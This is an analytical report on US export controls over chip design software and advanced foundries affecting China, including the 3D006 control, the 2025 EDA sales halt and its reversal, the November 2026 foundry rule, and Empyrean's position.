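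After 2020, manufacturing seems to have been a larger problem for Huawei than design software. The Kirin 9000s came out three years after the Kirin 9000 on a less advanced process, and no design software could have prevented that while Huawei was unable to use TSMC. Huawei and SMIC together are about five years behind TSMC, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a Bloomberg story. He Tingbo has also blamed restrictions on manufacturing technology for the company's slower progress. She had reason to emphasize those restrictions because she was presenting a way around them, but the release dates of the two Kirin chips support her explanation.

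The tools still mattered, but losing them probably did Huawei less damage because it had also lost TSMC. Old copies of design software become less useful with each new manufacturing process, and SMIC has stayed in the 7-nanometer class while TSMC has moved on to 3 and 2 nanometers. If Huawei had kept TSMC and lost only its design tools, it might well have been in serious trouble by 3 nanometers.

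Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two effects:

- Chips from the same SMIC process by a designer that can still buy current American tools. If its chips packed gates more tightly or used less power than HiSilicon's, the foundry could not be the reason, though the designers' skill might be.
- The same design taken through an American tool chain and a Chinese one, with the same foundry data. This would be the cleanest test. A Chinese company with legal access to both could run it, but might not want to publish the result.
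- Huawei's records of how many engineers, months and failed tape-outs each chip took before and after 2019. A company can hide poor tools by spending more, and a teardown of the finished chip won't reveal it.
- The expiry dates of Huawei's software keys, which the suppliers should have. They would show whether HiSilicon could have designed the Kirin 9000s on valid licenses.

The third item may matter most for judging the policy. If Huawei needed twice the staff to design each chip, the controls hampered it even though the chips came out. The controls also hurt the American suppliers, which lost a customer that was designing for TSMC's newest processes. Huawei has since had its engineers help improve the products of the suppliers' Chinese competitors.

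## The 2022 control on software for gate-all-around chips

The Entity List kept American design tools from Huawei but left most other Chinese companies free to buy them. In August 2022 BIS created a new code, ECCN 3D006, which requires suppliers to get an export license before selling any Chinese customer software "specially designed" for chips with gate-all-around transistors. It was unclear from the start which programs this covered. A Chinese company that wants such a chip also needs a foreign foundry to make it, and since 2025 BIS has put much more pressure on the foundries.

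### What the rule says

3D006 covers only software specially designed for developing chips with any gate-all-around structure, according to BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The software must also be specially designed either to turn a chip's code into its finished layout or to optimize power or timing.

BIS defines a gate-all-around transistor as a device whose gate surrounds all of its channels and controls the current in them. The definition doesn't mention a process node, so the control could cover a tool for gate-all-around chips of any size. The control doesn't cover a tool for 3-nanometer chips that use the older finFET transistors.

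BIS (2022) called gate-all-around technology key to reaching 3 nanometers and below, and said that gate-all-around chips could serve military and communications satellites because they tolerate radiation better. BIS acted early, since TSMC didn't start volume production of these chips until 2025.

The control originated in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. China is not a member. The members agreed on the software control at a meeting in December 2021, and each government then had to put it into its own law. BIS adopted it ahead of most of the meeting's other decisions, along with controls on two chip materials and a technique for gas turbine engines, because it considered all four essential to national security.

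The agreement probably added little to what the United States could have done alone, since American rules cover the software of all three main suppliers anyway. It would matter more if a European or Japanese company developed a competing tool. In September 2024 the United States worked with a smaller group of allies on further controls, as a webinar by the ESD Alliance (2026) recounts. These controls included ECCN 3E905, which BIS describes as covering technology for developing or producing gate-all-around chips. The United States may have bypassed Wassenaar this time because decisions there need every member's consent, and Russia is a member.

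The license requirement for 3D006 covers every country marked in one of the national security columns of BIS's country chart. China is marked, but close allies such as Japan and Germany are not. BIS had ruled out the use of a license exception called TSR for 3D006, and Synopsys and other companies asked BIS to allow it. TSR lets a supplier sell to many of the marked countries without a license if the customer gives written assurances about where the software will go. China wouldn't have qualified for TSR, so the dispute was about customers in other countries.

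### Which programs count

BIS published the control before settling what it covered, and in the same document asked the industry which features make a tool particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. It suggested looking at synthesis, place and route, timing, power, heat and signal quality. Companies had until September 14, 2022 to reply, a month before 3D006 took effect. BIS admitted that it could be hard to establish whether a given program was "specially designed", partly because the answer might depend on the supplier's confidential information.

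The control is hard to apply because one place-and-route program can lay out a 28-nanometer chip for one customer and a 2-nanometer chip for another. Gate-all-around transistors make more difference to circuit simulators and extraction tools. But 3D006 covers producing and optimizing a layout, and a circuit simulator does neither, so the control, read literally, fits the most specialized tools rather badly.

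Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens jointly asked BIS how "specially designed" applies to software that engineers also use for chips without gate-all-around transistors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). Synopsys separately wanted BIS to confirm that two exclusions in the term's general definition could release a tool from the control. Roughly, one covers a product that does the same job as an uncontrolled one already in production, and the other covers a product that its maker developed for both controlled and uncontrolled uses.

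Either answer would have caused problems for BIS. If the exclusions apply, nearly every commercial tool might be exempt from the control, since suppliers develop their tools for both old and new types of transistor. If they don't apply, Synopsys might need an export license to sell its main products to a Chinese company that designs only 28-nanometer chips.

Another problem, which the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics pointed out, is that the European Union has no standard definition of "specially designed". Each member state's agency interprets the term for itself, so governments that agreed on the same words in 2021 could be controlling different programs. The ESD Alliance's 2026 summary still describes 3D006 in those words.

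3D006 applies to a tool whether or not the supplier exports it with a foundry's process design kit. BIS could have tied the control to the kit, which is a much clearer sign of what the customer means to design. Its choice not to makes some sense, because the foundry decides who gets the kit and the tool supplier may never handle it.

A control can also depend on what the customer will do with the software, as BIS's separate rule on designing advanced chips to be made in China does. Such a control doesn't require classifying the tool. But it depends on what the supplier knows, and Cadence's dealings with the military university show that a sales department may prefer not to know. BIS has partly addressed this by also requiring a license when a supplier knows its software is for chips at a particular Chinese factory but doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced ones.

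### The contrast with 3D991

Most design software that 3D006 doesn't cover falls under 3D991, the code for much of what Cadence sold to the university. This broad class covers software for ordinary electronic components. BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, which means that exports to a few countries, not including China, require a license. A supplier can normally sell 3D991 software to any Chinese company that isn't on a restricted list and doesn't plan a restricted use.

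A tool's classification under one code or the other therefore determines whether most Chinese customers can buy it freely. The table shows how the two software controls would apply to a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List.

| Chip the company is designing | License needed under 3D006? | License needed because of the use? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometers, at a Chinese factory known to make only older chips | No | No |
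| 7-nanometer class, at SMIC | No | Yes |
| 3-nanometer finFET, at TSMC | No | No |
| 2-nanometer gate-all-around, at TSMC | Yes, if the tool is "specially designed" | No |
| Gate-all-around, at a future Chinese factory | Yes, if the tool is "specially designed" | Yes |

The codes also differ in how much damage BIS can do with them. A strict license policy for 3D006 would affect a few designs at the newest nodes. Extending the license requirement for 3D991 to China would affect almost every chip designer there, including those making chips for washing machines. BIS did this in May 2025.

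### What the control changed

There is little sign that 3D006 had much effect in its first few years. A working group of chip companies told BIS that the three leading suppliers had 5,000 to 10,000 customers, who could need licenses "when and if" anyone identified a specially designed program. The industry evidently wasn't sure in September 2022 that such a program existed. Only a small fraction of those customers design gate-all-around chips. Synopsys still earned almost $1 billion in China in fiscal 2024, though that doesn't show what it would have earned without the control.

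The control had little effect partly because Chinese companies depend on foreign foundries to make gate-all-around chips. SMIC has stayed in the 7-nanometer class, so a Chinese company would normally have to send a gate-all-around design to TSMC, Samsung or Intel. In October 2022, the month 3D006 took effect, BIS also began requiring an export license to ship powerful AI chips to China, including chips made abroad with American technology. Without a license, a foundry could not deliver such a chip, so the software to design it was of little use.

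The remaining Chinese designers were those working on phone processors and other chips that fell below the AI limits. TSMC could still make these chips for them, so 3D006 could have been the rule that stopped a 2-nanometer design, though how often it did is unknown.

The control could matter more if a Chinese foundry develops a gate-all-around process. An Nvidia chip designer told the South China Morning Post that China was unlikely to catch up with Synopsys and Cadence soon, because the two companies had spent at least 30 years building their expertise. A foundry needs good tools while it is developing a process, so a shortage could delay that work before any customer has a chip to make.

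Piracy is one of two possible ways around 3D006 that would remain. The working group warned that pirated software keeps all its essential capabilities and that its users may ignore export rules. The group's members had an interest in saying so, because the warning suggests that refusing licenses mainly costs them sales. The warning is also weakest for new processes, where unlicensed copies are least useful.

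The other is hosted software. According to the ESD Alliance webinar, providing software this way doesn't inherently involve an export, although downloading a program or creating controlled technology with it may. A supplier might therefore be able to offer a Chinese customer a hosted 3D006 tool without the license a download would require, but it would still have to check the customer and the use.

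### Why BIS turned to the foundries

BIS limits AI chips by performance under ECCN 3A090, so foundries have to find out how powerful a customer's chip will be. From 2023 they were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that this wasn't enough because some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the limit, and because a customer can order smaller pieces of silicon and have a packaging company combine them later.

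A foundry also may not know what a customer's chip is for or how well it performs. BIS noted that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design files, and that performance is hard to judge from them anyway. A layout with billions of shapes doesn't reliably show the chip's purpose either. But the foundry does know which process it is using and how big the chip is, so BIS based the new rule on those.

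Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors such as finFETs, is a restricted AI chip for data centers. The foundry or packaging company has to treat it as one unless it can rebut the presumption. The 2025 rule gave three ways to do that:

- The designer has the right status. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Apple, Nvidia and MediaTek. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as "authorized" if they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
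- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, so it doesn't have to read the design or take the customer's word. At 150 million transistors per square millimeter, a chip reaches the limit of 30 billion at 200 square millimeters. The limit applies to the whole package, so a designer can't avoid it by splitting a processor into several pieces of silicon in the same package. AMD's MI455X, with 320 billion transistors, has more than ten times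 the limit.

This left a Chinese phone company with a workable option. If its processor had 20 billion transistors and TSMC or an approved company packaged it, the transistor count was enough to rebut the presumption.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

BIS closed that route on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) deals mostly with Chinese companies that use AI chips in foreign data centers, but it also changes the presumption for foundries. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

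*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the foundry's and packaging company's attestations no longer count for designers in certain countries. The change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, Russia or another country in BIS's groups of concern. It also applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. These designers can rebut the presumption only by being approved or authorized.

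Chinese-owned companies were not eligible for either status under the 2025 rule. Unless BIS has changed that, they now need an export license for any logic chip at 16 nanometers or below that a foreign foundry makes for them, regardless of the chip's performance. The rule therefore covers the 3-nanometer phone processors that neither software control covered.

The effect was quick. The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on November 20, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC was giving instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below. A software cut-off, by contrast, can take two or three years to reach a customer whose license key is still valid.

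The stated aim was to let the US government oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. According to 이, the concern was Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia that split AI chips into parts below the transistor limit. Small designers had been the main users of the attestations, so a genuine start-up in Singapore with a modest 12-nanometer chip now has to get BIS's approval or an export license. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies could also lose some business because of the change. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

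Authorized status is also due to become harder to get. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved an April 2026 deadline to December 31. After that date, designers that aren't already approved can count as authorized for only 180 days after they apply. Designers outside the listed countries can still rely on the transistor count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

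### Foundry or tool supplier

For chips made at TSMC or Samsung, the foundry is a better place for a control than the design software. A tool supplier licenses a program for several years and usually doesn't see what the customer designs with it. A foundry handles each chip, knows its size and process, and can refuse to make or ship it. It can also stop halfway through a production run, after the customer has paid for the design and the masks. There are also only a few advanced foundries to supervise, compared with thousands of design software users.

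The foundry still has to know who its customer is, and it is no better placed to find out than Cadence was, because a front company can hide its Chinese owner from TSMC as easily as from a software salesperson. The transistor count was valuable because it didn't depend on the customer's honesty. For designers in the listed countries, the November 2026 rule replaces that measurement with a judgment about who they are. The new rule is stricter for companies that admit to having a Chinese parent, but it may give others more reason to hide one.

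Controls on foundries also do more damage than controls on design software when they block harmless chips. The foundry loses the whole production order and its customer loses a product, whereas a tool supplier would lose only a software sale.

The foundry control doesn't work when the foundry won't cooperate. SMIC has made 7-nanometer-class processors for Huawei despite the American rules, and BIS can't expect it to report a gate-all-around design or refuse to make one. For chips made in China, the United States has to restrict what the foundry and its customers need before production, mainly manufacturing equipment and design software. The 2022 control is therefore likely to matter most for a gate-all-around process that no Chinese foundry yet has in production.

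## The 2025 halt to sales in China and its reversal

For 40 days in 2025, Cadence and Siemens EDA needed an export license to sell design software in China, even for ordinary chips that the 2022 control did not cover. Synopsys was under similar restrictions for 34 days. The US government then dropped the requirement as part of a trade deal in which China promised to approve exports of rare earths faster. The halt was the broadest US restriction on design software so far, but it was too short to show how much a long one would hurt Chinese chip designers.

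### From the first letters to the withdrawal

BIS wrote to Cadence and to Siemens's American software subsidiary on Friday, May 23, 2025. The public learned of it the following Wednesday, when the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department had told the three suppliers to stop selling to Chinese groups. Cadence's shares closed down 10.7% that day and Synopsys's closed down 9.6%, according to the Sun-Gazette (2025). A department spokesperson said only that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China and had in some cases suspended export licenses or added requirements during the review.

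The newspaper's report about Synopsys was a day early. Synopsys said on May 28 that it had received no notice from BIS, according to Techstrong IT. The BIS letter arrived on May 29, and the company suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year the same day (Synopsys, 2025). On May 30 it told its staff in China to stop sales, services and new orders, according to a Reuters report on the internal letter, carried by the Taipei Times (2025). Synopsys also blocked Chinese customers from SolvNetPlus, its support website. The halt applied to everyone working in China, including local employees of foreign companies, so a European chipmaker's design office in Shanghai would also have lost service.

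The companies restricted access in China on different dates. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) reported that on May 29 a source at a Chinese chip design company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre but could still download Synopsys's. In *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), the head of Siemens's software business confirmed on June 4 that the company had restricted access.

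Donald Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on June 5, and their officials met in London the following week. As the talks began, Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, said the United States might ease some semiconductor controls that he called "very important" to China. Hawkins, in *Chip design software makers win US reprieve in China trade deal*, reports that the industry still did not know whether or when the software restrictions would end. The London talks did not end them immediately. According to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), by mid-June Synopsys had resumed selling some hardware and IP in China and reopened part of its support website, but it still could not sell its main tools to new customers.

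On June 27 China's Commerce Ministry outlined a deal under which China would review and approve applications to export controlled goods and the United States would cancel a number of restrictions, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). BIS withdrew the software restrictions on July 2. Synopsys (2025) described them as "rescinded, effective immediately", and Cadence used almost the same words in a filing that TipRanks published. The next day Hemmelgarn (2025) announced that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support.

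Some reports wrongly said the reversal covered only older chips. Ning (2025) wrote in *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* that the government had lifted the restrictions for manufacturing processes at 28 nanometers and above. None of the three companies mentioned such a limit. Siemens restored full access to everything under the two export codes it had restricted, and those codes apply regardless of the manufacturing process.

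The mistake may have come from confusion with older controls that stayed in force, such as the Entity List and the 2022 control on software for gate-all-around chips. On July 2, BIS also lifted its restrictions on exports by Enterprise Products, an American pipeline company. In its letter to the company, BIS gave a reminder that all other export rules still applied, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*.

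### What the letters required

Cadence gave the terms of its letter in a filing that TipRanks published. The company needed a license for software and technology under codes 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. The requirement covered exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. 3D991 is the broad code for ordinary design software, and 3E991 covers related technology, meaning technical information that a supplier might share when helping a customer. Software under the stricter code 3D006 already needed a license for China, so the letters extended the requirement to most other design software.

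BIS imposed the requirement through "is informed" letters, which have the same force as a published rule for the companies that receive them. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis wrote in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* that BIS had typically used such letters to control a specific item going to specific customers or destinations. The firm called the May letters novel because BIS named China itself as an unacceptable risk, so the suppliers needed a license for every customer there.

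The country-wide scope had some precedent. Kirkland & Ellis point out that in April 2025 BIS sent a letter restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 processor to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. But the H20 is a single product made for AI, while the software letters covered most of three companies' catalogs, including tools for designing the simplest power-control chips.

BIS can also issue a letter much faster than a rule. It didn't have to publish the 2025 letters or invite comments on them. Because the letters covered nearly everything, BIS avoided the question of which programs counted, which had been a problem with the 2022 control.

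This speed left the suppliers uncertain. Hawkins reports that officials offered little detail on what the companies could still sell. Cadence called the requirements complex and asked BIS to clarify them. Synopsys first told its staff that its letter broadly prohibited sales of its products and services in China, but found within about two weeks that it could sell some hardware and IP there.

The codes in Cadence's letter cover software and technology but not hardware such as emulators, which falls under 3B991. This may explain why hardware sales could resume. It is less clear why IP sales could resume, since some IP would seem to count as technology. Synopsys hasn't published its letter, and its terms may have differed from Cadence's.

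Because each letter binds only its recipient, BIS can also distort competition between American suppliers. For six days, Cadence and Siemens EDA were restricted while Synopsys, the largest of the three, could legally keep selling. That was too short for a customer to change its tools, but a gap of several months could have moved contracts from one American company to another without keeping any software out of China. BIS also restricted some smaller design software companies, according to Hawkins, which would have made it harder for Chinese customers to switch to them.

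### Why installed tools kept running

Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters prohibited updates, patches and other services but did not affect programs already installed in China, which needed no new export to run. Chinese designers could therefore continue their current projects with the versions they had until their license keys expired.

It is not obvious how long Chinese customers could have kept using Synopsys's tools after the halt. TrendForce, citing the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, reported that the company's contracts usually last two to three and a half years and that it issues a new key each year. Mydrivers concluded that customers could keep using the tools at least until their contracts ended, and afterwards without updates.

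Both conclusions were probably too optimistic. Since December 2024, BIS has given a renewal key the same export code as the program it unlocks. Synopsys would therefore have needed an export license to issue the next annual key, even in the middle of a contract. A customer that renewed in April 2025 could have used the tools only until April 2026. Once a fixed-term contract ended, the customer would have lost the tools as well as the updates.

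If annual keys come up for renewal evenly through the year, about 9% of Synopsys's Chinese customers would have reached a renewal date during the 34-day halt. Half would have done so within six months, and all within a year. A long halt would then have taken full effect two to three times as fast as contract lengths suggest. This assumes that BIS would have refused every license and that no customer could get an early or longer key.

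The loss of support could have caused trouble sooner. An engineer who found a bug in a tool shortly before tape-out could not get a patch. A team could keep using IP blocks it had already downloaded but could not download others, which would have been a serious obstacle for anyone just starting a design. The Taipei Times named two Chinese companies, Brite Semiconductor and VeriSilicon, that had said they used Synopsys's and Cadence's software.

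The best evidence that the halt changed what Chinese designers did comes from Synopsys. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call in September that the restrictions had "disrupted design starts in China". He was explaining disappointing results, so he had some reason to emphasize a cause outside the company's control. But the remark fits the way the restrictions worked. They made it risky to begin a new chip with American tools, while designers with half-finished chips could mostly carry on.

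### What the halt cost the suppliers

Investors welcomed the withdrawal, though the share price gains were smaller than the earlier losses. Synopsys and Cadence shares each rose by as much as 6% on July 3, and Siemens shares by as much as 3%. Design software makes up less than 5% of Siemens's revenue, so most of its rise probably had other causes.

The larger fall in Synopsys's shares came two months after the restrictions ended. On September 9 the company reported revenue of $1.74 billion for its third fiscal quarter, below the $1.77 billion analysts expected. It also cut its forecast of adjusted earnings for the year by about 16%. The shares lost more than 18% in after-hours trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025).

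That headline overstates the effect of the export restrictions. Ghazi also blamed trouble at a major foundry customer and missed "roadmap outcomes", as Futurum's *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025* puts it. Synopsys had spent heavily on IP for the foundry customer and expected to earn the money back in the second half of the year, but the customer pulled out. Kundojjala and colleagues trace the year's weak IP sales mainly to gaps in Synopsys's own range, such as the missing blocks for Intel's new process, and describe China as an additional problem.

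Synopsys's revenue from design tools and hardware rose 23% in the quarter, or about 16% without the $78 million from Ansys reported by DIGITIMES, even though the company had just been forbidden to sell software to one of its largest markets. Revenue from IP fell 8%, from $463.1 million to $427.6 million. The difference is probably due to how customers pay. They buy tools under contracts that last for years, so a halt of a few weeks hardly affects the revenue from them. They usually buy IP for a particular chip when they start designing it, so if they postpone the design, the sale is delayed or lost.

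Excluding Ansys, Synopsys's revenue in China fell 22% in fiscal 2025, a drop of about $218 million from $989.5 million the year before. The halt can't directly explain most of the decline. Even if Synopsys had earned nothing in China for all 34 days, it would have lost about $92 million at the previous year's rate, and it kept much of its contract revenue. Revenue from China was also already down 29% from a year earlier in the last quarterly results before the restrictions, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs*.

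Cadence was under the restrictions for six days longer and did better.

| | Synopsys | Cadence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from China, fiscal 2024 | $989.5 million (16% of total) | $550 million (12% of total) |
| Time under the 2025 restrictions | 34 days | 40 days |
| China in fiscal 2025 | Down 22%, without Ansys | Grew more than the company had forecast |
| Company's outlook for China in 2026 | Slower growth than the company as a whole | 12–13% of total revenue |

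Cadence expected total revenue of $5.9–6.0 billion in 2026, so its forecast implies $710–780 million from China, about 30–40% more than in 2024. It would be unlikely to expect that growth if it had lost its Chinese customers' confidence. The comparison with Synopsys is imperfect because Cadence has bought other businesses since 2024 and the two companies sell different mixes of products. Synopsys depends more on IP, where the halt seems to have done the most damage. Still, if the restrictions alone had caused Synopsys's decline, Cadence should have had a similar one.

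The cost to Siemens EDA is harder to estimate because Siemens doesn't publish its design software revenue from China, and market figures aren't a reliable substitute. Caixin put China's market at about $3.75 billion in 2024 and the three suppliers' share at 80–90%, or at least $3 billion. Synopsys and Cadence together reported only about $1.5 billion there, which would leave $1.5 billion or more for Siemens EDA, well over half of what it is thought to earn worldwide. Probably either the market estimate or the share is too high, or the two use different definitions. Xinhua, cited by the Taipei Times, put the share more cautiously at "more than 70 percent".

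Customers' distrust may do the suppliers lasting harm. Hawkins reports that suppliers worried in July that Chinese customers would look for other tools even though they had regained access. Yicai's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact* reported that shares in China's own suppliers rose when the restrictions began, so investors in Shanghai and Shenzhen evidently expected this too.

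Synopsys's managers have since said that companies they cannot sell to are looking for alternatives, usually local ones. That remark covers only customers who were still off limits, so it doesn't show how many others left because of the 2025 halt. Cadence's growth suggests that most Chinese customers who could buy American tools kept buying them. They may also have been signing up for more tools while they could, in which case the growth would be a poor guide to their plans.

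When Synopsys (2025) set its fiscal 2026 targets in December, it warned investors that the targets assumed no further changes to export controls or the Entity List.

### What the two governments exchanged

China had introduced export controls on rare earths in April 2025. The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, but China remained slow to approve exports, and American officials thought this violated the spirit of the agreement, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). Hawkins describes the restrictions on design software as part of the White House's response. The United States also restricted exports of jet engines and of ethane, which chemical companies use to make plastics.

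In the June deal, the United States promised to allow all three if China first sped up approvals as promised. The United States lifted its restrictions on ethane in two steps. It let tankers sail to Chinese ports in late June, then removed the license requirement on July 2, the same day it withdrew the software letters. This sequence suggests that American officials wanted to see minerals being shipped before they gave up their last means of pressure.

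In effect, each side dropped a recent restriction and returned roughly to the Geneva terms. China's controls were less than three months old and the American ones less than six weeks old. On this view the United States gave up little, since it gained something for dropping a measure that hadn't existed in April. But Hawkins points out that China also achieved an older goal of making export controls part of trade talks. American officials had previously treated them as a national security matter that was not negotiable.

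### Whether the order was a security measure

BIS told Cadence that its sales posed an unacceptable risk of military use in China. The concern had some basis. The Chinese military university NUDT had bought Cadence's tools for five years through a front company, and a license requirement for every Chinese customer would have exposed those sales even if no one at Cadence had identified the real buyer. Some officials had wanted such a control for years, and some still thought it should never have become part of a trade deal.

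The timing is hard to reconcile with this reason. BIS called the risk unacceptable on May 23 and withdrew the letters 40 days later, on July 2. Nothing obvious had reduced the risk in between, and none of the companies announced any new safeguard against military use.

The letter to Enterprise Products, a pipeline company, is even harder to explain. BIS required it to get a license if a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user, the same conditions it had imposed on Cadence. The Chinese military probably has little special need for American ethane. The repeated wording looks more like a legal formula that let BIS act quickly than the result of a separate study of each product.

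Ryan Fedasiuk, a former China adviser at the State Department, made a more specific case for keeping the restrictions. He told Bloomberg that design software was one of the few inputs to Huawei's chips that the United States had not restricted, and that doing so would have been a "decisive blow" to the company's next designs. But Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so American suppliers already needed an export license to sell it these tools. A license requirement covering all of China could still have hurt Huawei if unlisted partners were designing parts of its chips or buying tools on its behalf, but that would be a reason to investigate those partners. A decisive blow also seems unlikely because Huawei had kept designing chips for six years without regular access to the tools.

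The evidence much better supports the view that the halt was a bargaining chip. The United States restricted design software when Chinese approvals stalled, a senior official hinted at a concession barely two weeks later, and the restriction ended with the deal. Trivium China also saw the halt as a tactic to force progress in the talks, partly because a permanent ban would have been so disruptive.

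Officials may have supported the May letters for different reasons, some because they wanted a permanent control and others because they wanted something to trade. Hawkins reports that some officials were relieved that the United States gave up the restrictions on design software, which they considered less important than the limits on Nvidia's AI chips. The suppliers saw little reason at first to think the restrictions were temporary. That probably made the threat more effective, since China had no reason to wait for it to go away.

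Another interpretation, that the episode proved each country could hurt the other, is only half convincing. A factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets has to stop making the product that needs them, but a chip designer with a valid license key can keep working. By the time BIS withdrew its letters, perhaps a tenth of Synopsys's Chinese customers had reached a renewal date. China was therefore bargaining mostly over harm it expected, and the restrictions ended before it became clear how bad that harm would be.

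It is also unclear how much design software contributed to the deal. China wanted ethane and jet engines as well, and might have offered the same terms for those alone. The evidence of Chinese leverage is stronger, because the United States gave up several restrictions at once to get China to ship rare earths. A second confrontation over rare earths soon followed, and the United States again included software in its response.

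### The October threat and the truce that followed

On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader export controls on rare earths, meant to apply worldwide. Trump responded the next day by threatening to cancel a meeting with Xi. A few hours later he threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "any and all critical software", both from November 1, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025).

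Trump didn't define "critical software." Chip design tools would have been an obvious candidate, since BIS had restricted them that spring, but the phrase could also have covered operating systems, databases and industrial programs. A control that wide would have affected far more American and Chinese companies than the May letters did.

Neither threat took effect. Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October. China agreed to suspend the new controls and to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths and several other minerals, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The United States halted its plans for the 100% tariff, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also suspended for one year a BIS rule that extended export restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other lists to firms at least 50% owned by those companies.

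The fact sheet doesn't mention controls on software, so the United States neither imposed the threatened controls nor ruled them out. But the suspension of the affiliates rule matters to design software suppliers. Under the rule, a supplier would need an export license to sell even ordinary tools to a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed Chinese company, even if the subsidiary itself wasn't listed. To comply, the supplier would have to find out who owned its customers, which is harder than the name checks that Cadence got wrong.

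Critics thought the United States had again traded away export controls that should not be negotiable. In a letter to Trump on November 12, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) complained that he had turned the controls into "a chip to bargain away". They argued that earlier presidents had refused to negotiate over such controls and that the country had received very little in return. The truce got China to suspend the October controls, which is a larger concession than the senators suggested. Their broader concern is still reasonable, because China has a reason to restrict minerals again if doing so can get a U.S. control removed.

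The truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026, but both governments extended it by two months. BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule until January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). China extended its waivers for critical minerals and its suspension of measures against 27 American companies to the same date. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the two sides had proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts after a September summit in Washington but had not yet finalized them.

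Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. BIS's new rule on foreign data centers and foundries took effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule's changes includes no new control on design software. The truce had not stopped the United States from tightening its controls on AI chips, which American officials had kept out of the London deal.

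Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as a test of the US-China relationship. Before the summit, Chinese experts had urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times. China has used its own restrictions in much the same way.

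Chinese companies can therefore still buy most American design software without an export license, unless they are on the Entity List or working on one of the restricted kinds of chip. BIS could stop these sales with another round of letters, which would need no public notice and could take effect the day they arrived.

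## Empyrean and China's other design software companies

If BIS sent such letters again, many Chinese chip designers would turn first to Empyrean, China's largest supplier of design software. Its revenue in 2025 was CNY 1.32 billion (about $185 million), roughly a quarter of what Synopsys earned in China that fiscal year. Empyrean sells complete sets of tools for analog chips, memory chips and display panels. It still lacks important tools for processors and other large digital chips, and in autumn 2026 it was buying stakes in companies that make those tools.

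### Empyrean's origins and finances

State-backed engineers in China finished a chip design system called Panda in the early 1990s, when Western export controls made foreign tools hard to get. It lost ground once American suppliers could sell freely in China. Government and industry funds backed the founding of Empyrean in Beijing in 2009, according to SemiWiki's *Empyrean Wiki* (2020). Its owners include the state-owned China Electronics Corporation and the national chip investment fund. Its shares trade on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for younger companies, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Empyrean Soars on Plan to Take Over Fellow Chip Design Tool*.

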